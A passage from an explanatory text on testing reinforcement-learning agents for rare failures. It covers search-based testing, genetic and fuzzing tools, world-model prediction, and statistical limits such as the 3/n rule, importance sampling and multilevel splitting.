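Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, used a search to find dangerous situations in the video game Super Mario Bros. The search plays the game itself, without the agent:

1. Try an action and move to the next state.
2. If Mario dies, go back one step and try a different action. If no action is left, go back another step.
3. Stop at the end of the level. The actions that led there form the *reference path*.
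4. Mark each state on this path where some other action led to a dead end. These are the *boundary states*.

For example, suppose the robot in the corridor is 5 metres from the wall at speed 3 on a dry floor. If it keeps its speed, it gets to 2 metres, where even braking ends in a crash. The search therefore backtracks and tries braking at 5 metres, which lets the robot stop safely. The state at 5 metres is a boundary state because one wrong action there makes a crash unavoidable.

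To test an agent, the team replayed the reference path up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. They repeated each test ten times because the outcome depends partly on chance. An agent with a large set of actions lost a life in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right lost a life in 10%. The team found further failures by handing over control a little before or after the boundary state. These percentages don't show how often the agents lose a life in ordinary play, where they may rarely reach such states.

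### Breeding failures

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this for many generations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that uses whole runs of the agent as candidates. It selects for runs with a low reward, runs in which the agent rated its chosen action barely above the next best, and runs with a high predicted probability of failure. STARLA predicts failure with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that it trains on earlier runs.

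STARLA creates new runs in two ways. *Crossover* cuts two runs at states where the network estimates nearly the same action values, and joins the beginning of one run to the end of the other. This takes no simulator time, but the joined run may be impossible. *Mutation* changes one state slightly, for example by changing the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from there. At the end, STARLA replays the most promising runs in the simulator and discards those that the agent does not follow.

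The replay is somewhat lenient because, if the agent chooses an unexpected action, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead of the current one and lets it choose again. The team justifies this on the grounds that sensors are imperfect, but some of the failures may therefore require a sensor error.

In 5,441 runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures of an agent that balances a pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing. For an agent that drives a car out of a valley, it found 466 failures in 2,948 runs, compared with 390 for random testing. These results show that guidance can produce more failures, but the pole agent failed in about a third of its random runs, so the experiment doesn't show that guidance can find rare failures.

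### Small changes to the start

*Fuzzing* originally meant feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. For an agent, the input is usually the starting state. The tool MDPFuzz works roughly as follows:

1. Run the agent from a pool of starting states and record the rewards.
2. Pick a state from the pool, preferably one where small changes affect the reward strongly.
3. Alter the state slightly and run the agent again.
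4. Report any failure. If there is none but the reward fell, add the altered state to the pool.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each method ran five times on each task, for 12 hours each time. In random runs, the agents failed 1.1% of the time when driving a car out of a valley, 1.6% when walking on two legs over rough ground, and 7.2% when driving through a simulated city. To exclude unsolvable tests, the researchers counted a failure only if another, more reliable agent passed the same test.

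| Method | What guides it | Valley | Walking | City | Kinds of failure in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | variety of behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | a generative model of unusual starts | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | novelty | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
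| SeqDivFuzz | ending runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but its 291 failures in the city were of only two kinds, and this count varied widely between repetitions. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time on guidance. In the valley it completed about 627,000 tests, compared with 86,000 for CureFuzz.

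The methods also found failures from almost entirely different starting states, so an owner who uses only one method will miss most of the failures the others would find.

### Retraining on the failures

Kang and colleagues then continued training the walking agent on the failures each method had found, and repeated the 12-hour searches. They also ran each retrained agent from the same 1,000 random starts, 16 of which had made the original agent fail.

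| Source of the failures | Change in failures found by the same method | Change in failures found by random testing | Failures from 1,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 13 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | 19 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 17 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 16 |

After the agent was retrained on the failures that a method had found, the same method found fewer failures in five of six cases. But random testing found more failures after retraining on those from QDFuzz, G-Model or CureFuzz. The agent had probably got better at the situations that the method tends to generate and worse at others. Only retraining on the failures from SeqDivFuzz led all six methods to find fewer failures, with reductions of between 2% and 80%.

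A thousand runs are too few to rank the methods by the last column, but they show that retraining can cause new failures. After retraining on MDPFuzz's failures, the agent failed from 13 starts, including nine that the original agent had passed. Retraining had therefore fixed about 12 of the 16 original failures.

### The hardest cases first

PRT, a tool developed by Lin and colleagues, ignores the reward. The tester specifies which starting states make the task hardest, such as a cart close to the edge of its track. PRT tries those first and then spreads its tests as evenly as possible. Suppose one variable ranges from 0 to 1, both ends are hard, and there have been tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT next tests 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and then 0.5.

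The table shows the average number of tests up to and including the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | PRT | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 492 | 63 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 616 | 567 |
| Driving out of a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 | 656 |
| Walking like a human | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

MDPFuzz and QDFuzz use the reward to guide their search, but the reward can be useless or misleading when an agent is well trained. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward does not show which runs came close to failure. In the landing task, some safe starts in the middle of the range earn low rewards and draw the search away from the real failures. In the valley task, however, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests to find one. PRT needed more tests there, partly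 because the failures were not quite where the team had expected them. It still finished sooner, averaging 2.2 seconds to MDPFuzz's 4.7, because choosing its tests takes little computation.

MDPFuzz can beat random testing in one study and lose to it in the other because the studies measure different things. A method that finds one failure and then produces hundreds of variations of it scores well on the total number of failures found, but the variations don't help an owner who wants to know whether a nearly perfect agent has any failures.

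### Imagined runs

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of simulator runs by predicting failures with a world model, a network that learns how runs unfold from the agent's training log. From a new starting state, the model generates several runs step by step, predicting the agent's actions, the resulting observations and when each run ends. The average predicted chance of failure across these runs is the state's score. A search looks for starting states with high scores, and the tester runs only 50 of them in the simulator.

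With its best search method, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests of an agent that parks a car, 21.5 for a humanoid robot and 12.2 for a small car that drives by camera. The best rival predictors led to 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid may be due to chance. Imagining the run helped most with parking and driving but made little difference for the humanoid, probably because its starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

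Xu and colleagues also identified two problems with earlier evaluations. The first is that a training log records how the agent performed partway through training, and these results become outdated as the agent changes. When the team reran the logged starting conditions with the finished agents, 2% of the results changed for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for driving. Even the 2% matters because failures are rare, and in the parking task about 60% of the recorded failures had become passes.

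The other problem is that many searches begin with recorded failures and may simply return them. In one search on the driving task, an average of 36.8 of the 50 tests failed, but 33.0 of these failures were exact copies of failures in the log, and nearly all of the remaining 3.8 were of one kind.

### Three million clean runs

Suppose an agent completes n independent random runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies

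(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to a rule that lets an agent act without supervision after ten clean approvals. After ten clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. According to *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, it takes a few hundred runs to show that the probability of damage is below 1%.

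To support a limit of one failure in a million runs, the tester needs three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these runs take nearly three years on one machine or about a day on 1,000 machines. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same limit. If the developers fix the fault instead, the tester has to start the count again because the agent has changed.

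The formula counts runs rather than steps because the steps within a run depend on each other. To show that the chance of a failure in ninety days is at most 1%, the owner of the congestion controller would need about 300 ninety-day runs without a failure, or 74 years of simulated service.

The limit also assumes that the tester did not pick the agent because of its clean result. If a team tests 20 agents whose failure rates are all exactly 3/n, each has a 5% chance of a clean result, and there is a 64% chance that at least one gets one. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 6/n.

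Similar reasoning applies to tasks that an agent should be unable to do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. Such limits could inform decisions about agents with dangerous capabilities.

### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* extends this calculation to tests that do find failures. A tool runs the agent many times, checks a property in each run, and calculates an interval that should contain the true probability or average. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that works with any simulator that has the standard `reset` and `step` functions. The user can set the number of runs or let the tool continue until the interval is narrow enough.

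Many common methods assume that the average of the results follows a normal distribution. They calculate the interval as

average ± 1.96 s/√n

where s measures how much the results vary. If no run fails, s is zero and the interval has no width, whether the tester made ten runs or ten million. In one example, an agent crosses a grid with moving obstacles, and PyDSMC gives a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. The tool reached its target precision after 1,000 runs. But 1,000 clean runs leave collision rates of up to 0.3% possible.

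Gros and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. This is weaker than soundness in static analysis, since up to 5% of the intervals may be wrong. PyDSMC includes Clopper-Pearson, a sound method for yes-or-no properties whose one-sided version gives the 3/n limit. By default the tool uses methods that need fewer runs, so the user has to request a sound one.

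A sound method can still be a poor choice for rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which PyDSMC also offers, requires ln(40)/(2ε²) runs to estimate a probability to within ε with 95% confidence. For an ε of one in a million, that is 1.8 trillion runs. The number is so large because the formula has to work for every probability, including those near 50%.

Checking several properties at once also helps. The agent in the grid reached its goal in only 49% of runs, and the runs lasted 112 steps on average. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stands still until time runs out, which would also explain why it rarely hits anything.

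### Where the limit stops

A limit derived from 200-step runs applies only to the first 200 steps. The controller whose state grows by 0.1% per step would pass any number of 200-step tests and still fail at step 694.

The limit also may not hold in a different environment. Suppose that 1% of the test runs involve heavy traffic, but half of the runs in service do. If the agent fails only in heavy traffic, its failure rate in service is 50 times its rate in the test, so the owner has to raise the limit from 3/n to 150/n. If the test included no heavy traffic, the owner can't correct the limit this way.

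An agent that fails from one in a billion starting states will almost certainly pass three million random runs. Even a correct limit on its failure rate can become irrelevant if an attacker knows one of the states from which it fails.

The limit also applies only to the weights the tester ran. In the Breakout experiment by Tosch and colleagues, one of ten training seeds produced a very poor agent from the same code. To put an upper limit on the share of bad seeds, a tester has to count seeds instead of runs. If ten seeds all turn out good, up to 26% of seeds could still be bad.

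Some tests include a safeguard that the deployed agent will not have. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that clean approvals measure how often the agent fails while a person reviews its actions, but the operator needs to know how often it fails without review.

### From failures found to a failure rate

A search favors tests that are likely to fail, so the share of its tests that fail is not the agent's failure rate. When MDPFuzz tested the city driver, 15% of its tests failed, compared with 7% of random tests. DreamTest's search on the driving task found 36.8 failures in 50 tests, which would suggest a failure rate of 74% if the tests were a random sample.

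Testers can also underestimate the failure rate. Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on the agent that drives out of a valley, with up to 100,000 tests each time. It found no failures in 19 of the 20 attempts. Applying the 3/n formula to one of those 19 results would put the failure rate below 0.003%, but the rate in random runs was 0.056%, almost 20 times as high. G-Model had concentrated its tests in a part of the space that contained no failures.

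*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of tests. It weights each test by the probability of its starting state in service divided by that state's probability in testing. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed tests' weights divided by the total number of tests.

Suppose a search suggests that an agent fails mainly when it starts at high speed. Fast starts make up one in 1,000 runs in service, and the agent fails in one in 1,000 of them, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. The tester draws half of 200,000 tests from the fast starts and half from the rest. About 100 of the fast tests fail. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

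100 × 0.002 / 200,000 = 0.000001

which is correct. Without the weights, the tester would get 0.05%, which is 500 times too high. Seeing 100 failures in ordinary random runs would take about 100 million of them.

This estimate relies on the assumption that slow starts are safe. If the agent also fails in one slow start in a million, its true failure rate is two in a million, but the 100,000 slow tests will probably all pass. If one does fail, it gets a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps from one in a million to 11 in a million. Even if they all pass, the failure rate for slow starts could still be as high as 30 in a million by the 3/n formula. Importance sampling therefore measures a known danger with few tests, but ruling out unknown dangers still takes millions of ordinary runs.

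The tester also has to know how likely each test was to be chosen. A fuzzer that keeps adapting its choices usually doesn't provide these probabilities. The tester can instead use the search only to find dangerous regions, then draw new tests from a fixed mixture like the one above. DreamTest's score could help design that mixture. The score is not an accurate probability of failure, because the world model was trained on a disproportionate number of failures, but the weights would correct for this.

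Importance sampling works less well when the tester makes rare events more common throughout a long run. Suppose a floor is slippery at 1% of steps in service and 10% in the test. Each slip then multiplies the weight of the run by 0.1, and each step without a slip multiplies it by 1.1. After 1,000 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 10⁻⁶³. The average weight has to be 1, so almost all of the total weight comes from extremely unusual runs that the test will never include.

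*Multilevel splitting* avoids these weights by dividing the path to failure into stages. Suppose a congestion controller fails when a queue is full, and the queue has a 1% chance of becoming one-third full during a run. From there it has a 1% chance of becoming two-thirds full, and then a 1% chance of filling up. The tester makes 10,000 runs, saves the roughly 100 states in which the queue first becomes one-third full, and starts the next 10,000 runs from those. After three rounds, the tester multiplies together the share of runs that reached the next stage in each round and gets an estimate of about one in a million, whereas 30,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its state. The tester must also identify stages that lead up to the failure, which is easy for a growing queue but hard for a fault that occurs without warning.
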